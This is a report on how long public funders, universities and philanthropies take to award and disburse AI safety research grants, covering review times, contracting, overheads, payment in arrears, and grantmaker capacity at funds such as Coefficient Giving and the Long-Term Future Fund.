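Horizon Europe's mean time to grant is so close to the legal limit that staff may be treating the limit as a schedule, and nearly a quarter of grants still exceed it. Even if the Commission meets its new 14-month target for two-stage calls, an AI safety team would wait longer for a contract than AI Forge's projects are meant to last.

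UKRI would have to cut its median times by more than half to meet its targets. Its targeted calls are two months quicker than those where applicants choose the subject, perhaps because staff can recruit reviewers before the proposals arrive. Staff could do the same for a call on AI safety.

UKRI has supported AI safety research in two ways. It organised the peer review for the Systemic Safety Grants, and it contributed money to the Alignment Project, for which the AI Security Institute ran the review. The roles were reversed at NSF, where the science funder ran the review and Open Philanthropy contributed money. In both cases, the body that ran the review determined how quickly the money was awarded, so a funder that cannot speed up its own procedure can still contribute to a programme with a faster one.

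### The case for slow review

Public funders have good reasons to be careful. They spend taxpayers' money, often on work that few outsiders can judge, and a common deadline gives an unknown applicant and a friend of the programme officer the same chance of being read. According to the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026), competition with expert review is the best way to award funds. When the Board released the full report, Wanda Ward, the chair of its review commission, said that NSF must strive for greater accountability and show taxpayers what they are getting (NSF, 2025). Critics of the December changes fear that NSF will become worse at choosing the best proposals (McKenzie, *FYI science policy briefs*, 2026).

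How much would be lost depends on how far reviewers agree. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon sent 150 NSF proposals, half of which NSF had funded, to a second set of reviewers. The new scores would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half for a coin toss. Pier and colleagues found even less consistency in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications, and those who read the same application agreed no more than those who read different ones. But all 25 had eventually won funding, some after revision, so the reviewers were ranking proposals that were all fairly good.

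Agreement between reviewers is of little use unless their scores predict results. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after controlling for the researcher's record. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data and found that scores were poor predictors of later output among grants in the best fifth. Reviewers seem able to tell weak proposals from strong ones but much less able to choose among the strong. In a competition as selective as Horizon Europe, many important decisions are between strong proposals.

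This evidence has gaps. Citations are a poor measure of whether research prevented harm, and nobody can see what unfunded projects would have produced. Three of the four studies are about medicine, and none is about AI safety.

More reviewers do make a score more reliable. If the scores of two reviewers correlate at *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* reviews:

reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

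If *r* is 0.3, an assumed but plausible value, two reviews give a reliability of 0.46 and three give 0.56, so the critics have a point about the third review. But reaching 0.8 would take ten reviews, and no funder could find that many reviewers for every proposal. NSF could limit the loss of reliability by asking for a third review only when the first two disagree, although those applicants would wait longer.

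Gathering more opinions also cannot make up for an unclear criterion. NSF judges every proposal on its intellectual merit and its broader impacts, meaning its benefits to society. In the Board's survey, 96% of NSF staff said it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only a little more than half said the same of broader impacts. This is a serious weakness for AI safety proposals, because the benefit to society is the main reason to fund them.

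Expert reviewers may also score new ideas harshly. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau and colleagues, 2016), 142 researchers at a medical school scored 15 proposals and gave lower scores to highly novel ones. NSF plans to try "Golden Tickets", which would let one reviewer champion a proposal that the rest of a panel would reject. That could help an unusual safety project, though it would depend on one person's judgement.

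These findings do less to weaken the argument from accountability. A public funder can justify a decision by showing that people without a conflict of interest judged the proposal by published criteria, even if another panel would have chosen differently. That requires written reasons, but under its reform NSF now asks for panel summaries of only three to five sentences, while the Board wants more detail, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. Applicants still receive the individual reviews, but a team that cannot tell why the panel turned it down may lose more time on a second failed attempt than the shorter summary saved.

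None of these safeguards requires six months. Waiting two months for a panel date doesn't improve a review, and the funder can check for conflicts of interest while the reviews are coming in. NSF could keep every review and still cut much of this waiting by booking reviewers before the deadline.

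## Turning an award into research at a university

A researcher who wins a grant usually cannot spend any of it right away. The university must first accept the funder's terms, sign the agreement and open an account. The project may also need partners, ethics approval, new staff and computing power. The UK AI Security Institute wanted most winners of its Alignment Project grants to complete these steps in about four weeks. Applicants objected during the call that this left no time to recruit anyone, and the institute replied in writing.

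### Approval, signature and an account

The university's research office first reviews the agreement, checking the budget and looking for terms the university cannot accept, such as a right for the funder to hold back publication. If it finds any, it negotiates, which can take from a few days to a few months, according to Michigan State University.

At Penn State, the median industry contract took 22 days in fiscal year 2023 and 14 days in 2026, measured from the day the office received the agreement to the day both parties had signed, according to *Office of Sponsored Programs Processing Times*. Industry testing agreements took two days in 2026. Older benchmarks from the consultancy Huron, in *Using Metrics and Benchmarks to Support*, put the average negotiation at 17 to 22 days across groups of universities. A government grant with fixed terms may go faster than an industry contract.

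University figures for how long agreements take can miss slow cases. Penn State leaves out security reviews, and the University of Virginia warns that its averages keep changing until it has signed or abandoned every agreement it received. Virginia attributes much of the variation to the time agreements spend with the researcher's department or an outside party. A researcher can shorten that time by answering the university office's questions the same day.

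Once the award is signed, finance staff open an account that the team can charge its costs to. The University of Kentucky's *Sponsored Project Services Lead Times Guide* allows 2 to 3 days for one office, 3 to 10 for a second and 3 to 5 for a third, or 8 to 18 days in total if they work one after another. Missing documents can add a week or two. Michigan State University's *OSP Metrics* gives a five-day target for the university's accounting step. *It's About Time*, by Zappi, Perkins and Demarco, describes how concerns about slow set-up led Rutgers, which receives about 4,000 awards a year, to study its turnaround times.

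If a university took as long as Penn State to sign the agreement and as long as Kentucky to set up the account, a team would have its account 22 to 32 days after the agreement arrived. The Alignment Project allowed about 28 days, so the paperwork alone could take up the whole period even if nobody made a mistake.

University research and finance offices can do some of the paperwork before an award is made. The AI Security Institute advised applicants to involve these offices early, particularly to work out overheads. But offices at hundreds of institutions then work on applications that mostly fail.

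### Partners and ethics approval

A project shared between institutions needs further contracts. In the Alignment Project, the institute signs only with the host, which pays its partners, makes its own agreements with them and bears the risk if one fails to deliver. Each partner's research office may also have to review the terms. If each of three partners independently has a 70% chance of signing within two weeks, the chance that all three do is 0.7³, or about 34%. Meanwhile, the host can start any of its own work that doesn't depend on a partner's data or staff.

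University ethics committees review research on people, so an experiment on whether a chatbot can talk volunteers into false beliefs would normally need their approval, while a study of a model's internals usually would not. When one applicant asked whether the institute would withhold money until a committee had approved the project, the institute said it would decide case by case. It asked applicants to declare any approval they needed so that it could tell them whether funding could start conditionally.

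A conditional start would let a team write its software and prepare its materials during the review. A researcher can also apply to the ethics committee before the funder decides, but the effort may be wasted if the funder says no.

### Hiring

The applicant who raised recruitment pointed out that any delay in hiring would reduce the time left for the project. The institute replied that applicants could include recruitment in their timelines, and that it would not reject a strong proposal just because the team needed to hire. It also offered to consider later start dates for new faculty members who were still recruiting.

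This answer makes the start date less of a problem, but a short project still loses much of its research time to hiring. If hiring takes four months, the new researcher works for only two months of a six-month project, compared with 20 months of a two-year one. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and a grant of that length makes sense mainly for teams that already have their staff.

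A late hire can also cost the host money. The AI Security Institute requires grantees to finish on the agreed dates. If a team cannot complete its project and has no valid reason, the funders may end the grant or ask for a partial refund. Hosts cannot budget a reserve for such delays, because the institute's *Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes contingency costs.

PhD students are often already at the university, but most could not lead a project because the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host for the whole grant. If a shortlisted team had named a student without a contract as lead, the institute planned to ask for an employed colleague to lead instead. Changing the lead should take little time, but the student then depends on someone with other commitments. A student might qualify in countries where universities employ most of their doctoral researchers, such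 as the Netherlands.

The grant could pay for a student's work on the project but not for a full four-year PhD. A university that recruits a new student for a 12-month project therefore has to find about three more years of funding elsewhere.

The interruption is longer if the lead researcher changes university, because the move ends the funding agreement. The funder would have to be willing to make a new agreement with the new university, and anyone hired for the project would still have a contract with the old university.

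### Computing power

The institute's cost rules favour renting computing power over buying it. They allow spending on cloud computing and equipment used mainly for the project, but exclude capital spending for long-term use, which could rule out a large server. Renting is also usually quicker, since the university doesn't have to run a tender and wait for delivery.

Applicants could also request dedicated hardware from the fund's computing budget if their work needed it for security or safety. But when applicants asked how the institute would allocate its cloud credits, it said details would follow, so a team that needed computing from the first day would have been wise to budget for some.

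### Payment in arrears

The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, after the host has reported on its milestones, so the host has to advance the money. The project's average grant of £450,000, spent evenly over 18 months, comes to £25,000 a month. If the payment for January arrives at the end of February, the host has by then spent £50,000 of its own money. If a query about the report delays payment by another month, the sum rises to £75,000.

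When a grant is paid in arrears, a large university can easily cover the costs until the money arrives. A small non-profit may not have the reserves, and it can't wait for the first payment before hiring, because that payment depends on the new hire's work. Payment in arrears therefore excludes some of the independent organisations that could otherwise start fastest. The institute's financial checks may exclude others.

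In exceptional circumstances the institute may make one payment in advance, with the arrangement written into the funding agreement. A small organisation should ask about this while preparing its full application. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund has the same terms. That fund originally made a single payment at the end of a project, so the host of a £200,000 project had to finance all of it until then.

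Hosts outside Britain also face currency risk. They convert their budget into pounds at the exchange rate on the day they apply, but receive the pounds later. If the pound falls 5% against the host's currency in between, the host loses the equivalent of £22,500 on a £450,000 grant.

Frequent payments reduce the amount a host university has to advance. Virginia Commonwealth University draws down money under its letters of credit about twice a month, according to its *Grants & Contracts Standards*. Horizon Europe normally pays part of a grant near the start.

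### Indirect costs

A university charges indirect costs as a percentage of some of a project's direct costs, such as salaries and travel, which together are called the base. At a rate of 50%, the university receives another 50 cents for every dollar in the base (Zhang, 2026, *Congress Pushes Back on Trump Indirect Cost Caps*). US federal rules exclude several items from the base, including equipment, tuition, rent and the part of each payment to a partner that exceeds $50,000 (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants*).

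Here is the budget of an invented AI safety project.

| Item | Direct cost | Counted in the base |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cloud computing | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Travel | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Server | $80,000 | $0 |
| Student's tuition | $30,000 | $0 |
| One partner institution | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $480,000 | $320,000 |

Each university negotiates its rate with the government, usually for two to four years. Economists who studied 354 institutions with NIH grants in 2025 found an average of 58%, as the Congressional Research Service reports. At that rate:

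indirect costs = 0.58 × $320,000 = $185,600

total grant = $480,000 + $185,600 = $665,600

The university receives about 39 cents for indirect costs for each dollar of direct costs, far less than the 58% rate suggests. The economists found a similar gap, with an average effective rate of 42%. Indirect costs make up 28% of this hypothetical grant, the same as their share of all NIH funding awarded in fiscal year 2025.

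The choice of base also affects decisions about computing. An $80,000 server adds $80,000 to the grant, but $80,000 of cloud computing, the quicker option, adds $126,400 unless the university exempts cloud services.

Other funders pay much less towards indirect costs. Many private foundations allow 15% or less. On the same base, 15% comes to $48,000, which is $137,600 less than the federal payment. Horizon Europe pays a flat 25% of most direct costs, and the law caps the rate for the US Department of Agriculture's research programmes at 30%.

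The Alignment Project let hosts claim no overhead, claim 20% of labour costs, or, if they wanted their full costs, calculate a figure for the AI Security Institute to review. The 20% option would bring only $40,000 on this budget, but the institute said it could process such applications "much faster" because it needed no further documents.

Universities dispute the comparison with foundations. Two of their associations told the government that foundations and federal agencies classify costs differently, so a foundation may pay directly for something a federal agency treats as overhead. Foundation grants are also fewer than federal ones, so universities can subsidise them more easily. Non-profit organisations funded 8.4% of US basic research in 2022, and the federal government funded 39.6%.

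A donor who wants a quick start should ask whether the university accepts the proposed overhead rate without special permission. If a dean has to approve an exception, the donor may save money on overhead but delay the start of the research by weeks.

### The US dispute over a 15% cap

In 2025 NIH, the Department of Energy, NSF and the Department of Defense each tried to cap indirect costs at 15%. Universities and their associations sued and won all four cases, according to the American Council on Education's *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates* (2026). A judge struck down NSF's cap seven weeks after NSF announced it. In January 2026 an appeals court upheld the ruling against NIH, and the government did not take the case to the Supreme Court before the deadline. *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026), from FABBS, a federation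 of behavioural and brain science societies, reports that the government also dropped its appeals in the other cases.

Congress has also blocked a cap. The law funding NSF for fiscal year 2026 requires the agency to apply negotiated rates as it did in 2024. *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), compiled by APLU, an association of public universities, gives the text and shows that a House committee has approved the same wording for 2027.

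The administration's 2027 budget again proposes a 15% cap on NIH overhead costs, but leading Republican senators oppose a uniform cap, according to Roll Call's *Senators spurn budget request for NIH overhead cost cap* (2026). The Senate's draft bills would also keep the 2024 rates. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and as of mid-November negotiators had not settled the bills' final wording, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

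For now, a university applying to NSF can budget at its negotiated rate. It has more reason to worry about losing a grant it has already won. A rule proposed by the White House budget office in May 2026 would let agencies end or suspend a grant whenever they decide it is in their interest to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The office cannot finalise the rule before mid-December, but NSF has proposed a similar one, according to Knott's *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026).

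University associations have proposed replacing negotiated rates with the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. It would charge most overheads to individual projects in dollars and limit general administration to 15% of the award. This would end negotiations over rates and make it clearer what the money pays for, but staff might have more to calculate for each proposal.

### Paperwork and delay

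Administrative work takes up researchers' time even when it doesn't delay the start of a project. In 2018 the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US research institutions and federal agencies, surveyed lead researchers on federal grants. The 11,167 who responded estimated that 44% of their time on these projects went to administrative requirements, including proposals and reports. Surveys in 2005 and 2012 found 42%. These figures are estimates from memory, and researchers annoyed by paperwork may have been more likely to respond.

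Researchers spend much of their application time on proposals that fail. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed 285 researchers who had applied to Australia's main medical research funder. A proposal took 34 working days on average, so the round's 3,727 proposals would have taken about 550 working years. Only about a fifth won funding, which means more than 400 of those years went into failed proposals. Proposals that took longer to write were not significantly more likely to succeed.

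In Horizon Europe, about six eligible proposals fail for each one that succeeds. If each proposal takes its coordinator about 40 working days, coordinators spend about 240 working days on failed proposals for each successful one, in addition to the time their partners spend.

A funder can reduce administrative work without reducing delays, and vice versa. Spending two days a month on reports takes up a researcher's time but need not delay the start of a project, while waiting three months for a new colleague to arrive can delay it but takes almost no work. The Alignment Project's requirement for a full record of staff time adds paperwork without delaying the start, whereas its 20% overhead option reduces both paperwork and delay.

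### Ways to start sooner

An advance account lets a team charge costs before the grant agreement is in force. Virginia Commonwealth University aims to decide on a request within seven working days and open the account within five more. US federal rules let agencies accept costs from up to 90 days before an award, but if the award falls through, the university has to pay, often from the department's budget. The proposed federal rule would make relying on a grant riskier even after it is signed. The safest early spending is on things the department could use anyway, such as the salary of someone it wants to keep.

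A funder and a university that expect to work together repeatedly can negotiate one master agreement and add a short document for each project. Penn State's testing agreements take two days, which suggests how quick routine contracts can be, although these agreements are probably simpler than research grants. Negotiating a master agreement may take months, so it does little to speed up a single urgent project. The agreement also commits both sides to terms, such as when to publish dangerous findings, that may not suit later work.

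Researchers without a suitable host can use a fiscal sponsor, an established non-profit that receives and manages a grant for them, usually for a fee. The institute said it would usually pair independent researchers with such an organisation. Using a sponsor is quicker than founding a new non-profit, and the Alignment Project would not have paid the costs of incorporation. But the sponsor controls the money, so if it gets into financial or legal trouble, its projects may have to stop. The researchers may also lack a university's ethics committee and computing facilities.

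Some universities have bridge funds, which pay for work until outside money arrives, or award small grants of their own. If a university sets aside £500,000 and lends each project £50,000 for four months, it can support ten projects at a time, or 30 a year. If one grant in ten never arrives, the fund loses £150,000 a year and needs topping up. Such funds may also favour established researchers whom the university trusts to win the grant. Even a rich university may not have enough money available at short notice. In 2020 the Yale team behind SalivaDirect, a saliva test for Covid-19, turned to an outside rapid fund.

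A university saves the most time by using staff it already employs. It can pay a few researchers and engineers from core funds and move them to urgent projects as grants arrive. It has to keep paying them between grants, though, and each move delays the work they leave. They may also lack the right skills. A good engineer may need a month to learn interpretability methods, but that is much shorter than a four-month search for a new hire.

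## Getting a decision from a philanthropic fund

A philanthropy can give a researcher money without holding a competition, which is its main advantage for urgent work. It can also close a programme at short notice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropy in AI safety, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). It helped to pay for NSF's safety call. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

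### How a foundation decides

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. An employee called a grant investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they like the idea, the investigator spends one to three months examining it, or four to six if the grant is complex or runs for several years. This takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, up from the 2 to 10 hours that Open Philanthropy used to estimate. The investigator then makes the case in a longer note, and senior staff usually decide within one or two weeks.

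A private donor can skip most of the advertising, outside review and written reasons that public funders need to justify their decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), which recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to make, gives no feedback to applicants it turns down. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants until 2026, stopped requiring grantees to appear in its public reports.

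Some of the ways funds save time disadvantage outsiders. One former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund decided not to return because they were sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. Applicants can also do a lot of work and then be refused, though a few funders compensate them. Under Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy*, some teams that asked an applicant for significant time and then refused the grant recommended paying up to $2,500 for the first 2 to 10 hours and up to $250 for each further hour.

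Philanthropies still have to obey tax and sanctions law. Coefficient Giving usually sends its grant recommendation to a partner, such as a foundation, which checks the recipient and pays. For a US charity, the check is little more than a search of the tax authority's database. For a foreign non-profit, the check commonly takes 45 to 90 days, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, unless the organisation already has a certificate that the funder can buy.

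Coefficient Giving reports that in 2024 this last stage, from the start of formal approval to payment, took a median of 22 days for individuals and US non-profits, 40 for foreign non-profits, 50 for US universities and 76 for foreign universities. A US team was therefore typically paid four weeks sooner if its host was a non-profit rather than a university. If the investigation took two months and the internal decision ten days, the whole process would have taken about three months for a US non-profit and nearly five for a foreign university.

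More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving's senior staff approve are funded, so a team can reasonably start interviewing candidates before the contract arrives. Spending money that early is riskier because, by default, a grant takes effect when the last party signs, and the grantee cannot charge earlier costs to it.

A university may also have trouble accepting Coefficient Giving's limit on overhead, which is 10% of direct costs and not negotiable. Some universities waive overhead on gifts, and the funder may agree to structure a grant as a gift, but then the university's gift office also has to process it.

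### Coefficient Giving's calls

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research in 21 areas, with about $40 million to spend over five months. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) asked for a 300-word expression of interest and promised an answer within about two weeks. Invited applicants had no strict deadline for the full proposal, but staff recommended sending it within six weeks and would try to decide roughly two months after that. A small grant would probably require only the proposal and a short video call.

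If the staff met both targets and payment took the median time for 2024, a team at a US university that spent six weeks writing its proposal would have received its money about five and a half months after the first 300 words. With a proposal written in one week, the total would have been a little over four months.

Neither the call nor Coefficient Giving's account of its process gives applicants' actual waiting times, but notes that staff added to the call suggest that waits grew longer. Although the call closed on 15 April 2025, the form stayed open for another three months, mainly for applicants whom staff had asked to revise and resubmit. During that period, staff warned that they would reply more slowly than normal because most of them had moved on to later stages. They also dropped a 15 July deadline for full proposals to spread out the work, and kept considering proposals into August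 and September. But they expected to become more selective as they moved to other projects, so a team that took longer over its proposal lowered its chances.

Money was probably not the constraint. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* reports that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, although that total includes grants outside the call.

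Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance promised to answer most expressions of interest within one week and all of them within three, and then to answer the full proposal within another three weeks. A yes to the full proposal only meant that an investigation would begin, so the funding decision came later. An applicant who waited the full three weeks at both steps, and then had an investigation of typical length, would have got a decision 11 to 21 weeks after sending the first form, plus the time spent writing the proposal.

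Staff had hoped to keep the governance call open indefinitely, but closed it on 25 January 2026 to spend more time looking for gaps in the field and people to fill them. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026, and 18 days later the organisation announced that it was winding down its whole forecasting fund. Staff kept reading the proposals but expected to fund fewer than they had announced.

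Coefficient Giving also sped up its decisions in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The staff approved an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after their first conversation with him. This is an actual time rather than a target, but it may not be typical, because the funder chose this one grant as its example and Tsimerman has a Fields Medal. The 12 days also don't include the wait for payment, which Coefficient Giving can't make until the new institute legally exists and has a bank account.

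### How the Long-Term Future Fund slowed down

The Long-Term Future Fund, which opened in 2017, paid for projects that were usually too small for Coefficient Giving, such as a few months of independent research. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of charitable funds connected with the effective altruism movement. Its managers mostly had other jobs in the field and worked on the fund for 3 to 10 hours a week. They believed that people doing the work were better judges of it than full-time grantmakers.

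In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. During this time its chair, Asya Bergal, replaced three rounds a year with rolling applications, which attracted projects that other funders could not consider.

The fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. The mean was 54 days, but Bergal calculated it over the fund's whole history, so comparing the two gives only a rough idea of how late the slowest responses were. Bergal admitted that a few applicants had waited a very long time and that the fund could not reliably answer urgent applications in time. Someone with experience in non-profit fundraising guessed that two months was still faster than about 80% of institutional funders.

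Under the old system, the managers could set aside a few busy weeks for each round. With rolling applications, they had to track a separate deadline for each applicant every week, alongside their main jobs. Several managers left. Much of the work ended up waiting for Bergal, the part-time chair, who gave a second opinion on most applications and had to spend longer on those a new manager had read. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which ended a large source of funding for AI safety. More people applied, each decision mattered more, and at least one manager was busy with the aftermath.

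A fund like this can slow down quite suddenly. In the simplest model of a queue, where applications arrive at random and the staff deal with them one at a time, the average time to a decision is:

time in weeks = 1 / (*c* − *a*)

Here *c* is the number of applications the staff can decide in a week and *a* is the number that arrive. If the staff can decide ten and nine arrive in an average week, a decision takes one week. If 9.8 arrive, it takes five weeks, though the staff have only 9% more work. If more than ten arrive, the backlog grows until the staff speed up, turn more people away or close the fund. The model leaves out delays such as waiting for a reference, so real times are longer.

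An outsider can estimate the wait for a decision by dividing the number of pending applications by the number that arrive each week. The Long-Term Future Fund once had more than 100 pending. If 17 a week were still arriving, as in 2022–23, the average application was taking about six weeks.

Later, after complaints about delays, Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, gave new figures for all its funds. The mean time was 14 days for applications from the previous 30 days, 23 for the previous 60 and 25 for the previous 90. But nobody who applied in the last 30 days can have waited longer than 30 days, and Parikh had included applications that were still open. If those counted at their age so far, and every application really took *T* days, the newest ones would count at only half of *T* on average. The mean for a window of *W* days, where *W* is at least *T*, would then be:

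reported mean = *T* − *T*² / (2*W*)

For a true time of 30 days, this gives 15, 22.5 and 25 days, almost exactly Parikh's figures. Real times varied, since the medians for the two longer windows were only 20 days, but the first figure does not reliably show that a typical wait was about two weeks. One critic suggested a better method, which is to count only applications at least three months old, state what share still have no answer, and give the 95th percentile as well as the median.

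EA Funds later stopped making grants for two months while it merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. According to *EA Funds grantmaking pause runs 1 June*, staff would not process requests received after 9 May until 1 August at the earliest. A team that applied on 10 May would therefore have waited at least 83 days for staff to start processing its request.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers closed it in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh explained that the managers thought their other work was more valuable, and that other funders now made many grants of this kind. Some of the grants Parikh most wanted to make, such as those to individuals and companies, had also taken a lot of time because they were legally complicated for the host charity. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and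 similar projects.

Most applicants who had let the fund share their applications did not have to apply again, because staff passed the applications to Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors pool their decisions. Its first round had a deadline of 23 August and was due to produce recommendations on 23 October, 61 days later. Lightcone Commons plans to hold a round about every three months.

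EA Funds opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on the day it announced the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund. The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and makes grants of about $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Lundin declined to publish response times until the fund could stand behind them, and warned that answers would be slower in the first months. He asked people to judge the fund by its quarterly reports, the first of which was due before the end of 2026. Withholding response times is more honest than publishing an untested target, but it leaves early applicants without a timeline to plan around. The old fund's record is also of little help. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* declines to extend its favourable view of the old fund to the new one, which has different managers and a somewhat different remit.

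### Funds that decide in rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund holds one main round a year. It hires experts, called recommenders, who assess the round's applications and say how much they would give to each. There were twelve recommenders in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). To be sure of a place in the round, an applicant must first win a speculation grant, a quicker award that the fund makes all year. The fund gave these dates for its 2026 main round.

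| Step | Date | Days after deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | 22 April 2026 | 0 |
| Last day to win a qualifying speculation grant | 6 May 2026 | 14 |
| Recommendations (planned) | September 2026 | 132–161 |
| Payment (planned) | By the end of 2026 | Up to 253 |

The fund used to hold two rounds a year, so a team that just missed a deadline could try again about six months later. If the 2027 deadline also falls in April, a team that missed the 2026 one by a day will get its answer 16 or 17 months after it first tried. The fund has been more dependable about the amount it grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that the total in every round from 2019 to 2024 was within or above the announced range. The list does not include the dates when grantees received the money.

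Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, backs the Alignment Project and also holds its own calls, mainly for academics. Its 2026 call on trustworthy AI opened on 18 February, according to Granted AI, a grant search service. Proposals were due on 17 May, and Schmidt Sciences promised decisions in "Summer 2026". If that means 21 June to 22 September, the wait after the deadline would be 35 to 128 days. That range is too wide for someone who has to accept or refuse a job.

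University applicants may need to be ready before the funder's deadline. For a Schmidt Sciences call on interpretability due on 26 May 2026, the University of California, Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) told staff to submit an internal form before the university's own deadlines.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The fund issued several calls in late 2024 and received over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published some time after June 2025, lists 11 winners, who shared more than $5 million. That was at least five months after the calls, but the winners already had their money, so they must have heard earlier. In June 2025 the non-profit that managed the fund announced that it was closing, and the Forum, an industry body, took over. The Forum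 plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined, urgent projects.

The next table puts the funds on one clock, from the full application or the deadline to the decision.

| Fund | Days to decision | Target or record |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | Median 29 | Record |
| Long-Term Future Fund, all years to 2023 | Mean 54 | Record |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 technical safety call | About 60 | Target |
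| Lightcone Commons, first round | 61 | Target |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 trustworthy AI call | 35–128 | Target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | 132–161 | Target |

All of these times are shorter than NSF's average of six and a half months, but only the Long-Term Future Fund's are records of actual waits, and that fund has closed. A public funder can also be faster than a private one. Successful applicants to the UK AI Security Institute waited at most 128 days from full application to announcement, less than the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to take.

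### Are there too few grantmakers?

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, argued that the field had plenty of money but too few people to give it away. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants that year. Muehlhauser estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If a post stayed empty, that money would usually go unspent for another year. The organisation often hired fewer people than planned, and had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

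The writer Scott Alexander, who has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced. He named five organisations, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo, that could each make good use of another $10 million immediately. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two, some without long experience in AI safety, to direct millions of dollars using fairly simple judgements about which groups are good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it does more harm than good.

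Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons. It may want donors other than Coefficient Giving, or its next project may be worth doing but less valuable than other grants. It may also have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for an investigator. In any case, recommenders respond to applications, while most of the new staff would work out what the field lacked, find someone to start it and help them begin. Muehlhauser had explained in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that this takes much more staff time than handling renewals and applications.

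The last two of Muehlhauser's reasons are staff shortages, so they support the original argument, but they also imply that worthwhile grants were waiting in a queue. Alexander's five grants would come to $50 million, about a twentieth of the year's total. A funder could award that much quickly using simple judgements, but would still face the harder decision of where to put the rest.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has rough estimates that allow a comparison between funders.

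| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Number of grants | Staff | Grants per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | 70 | $5.7 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | 8 | $4.4 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | 2 | $5.0 million |

The staff numbers are from mid-2026 and leave out temporary recommenders, so small differences between funders aren't meaningful. Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025 is $351 million, probably because it counts fewer kinds of work. Still, all three funders gave away about $5 million per employee, though their methods differ greatly. If Coefficient Giving gave away $1 billion with the same 70 people, that would be about $14 million each.

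In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, after shortening its investigations and making much larger grants. It recently granted $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who launched the Alignment Project as the UK institute's chief scientist. This partly supports Alexander, because procedure had been limiting funding as well as the number of staff had. But Coefficient Giving's leaders still named staff time as the main limit on their work.

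Larger grants do little for small applicants, whose requests also take up investigators' time but are for far less money. The AI governance call advised anyone seeking less than $200,000 a year to try other funders first. Some people who run small funds see the shortage differently. Lundin thinks the field lacks organisations able to use the money, and that a first cheque of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. Parikh doubts that more hours of evaluation would help most, and would rather have people who notice important ideas that others have overlooked.

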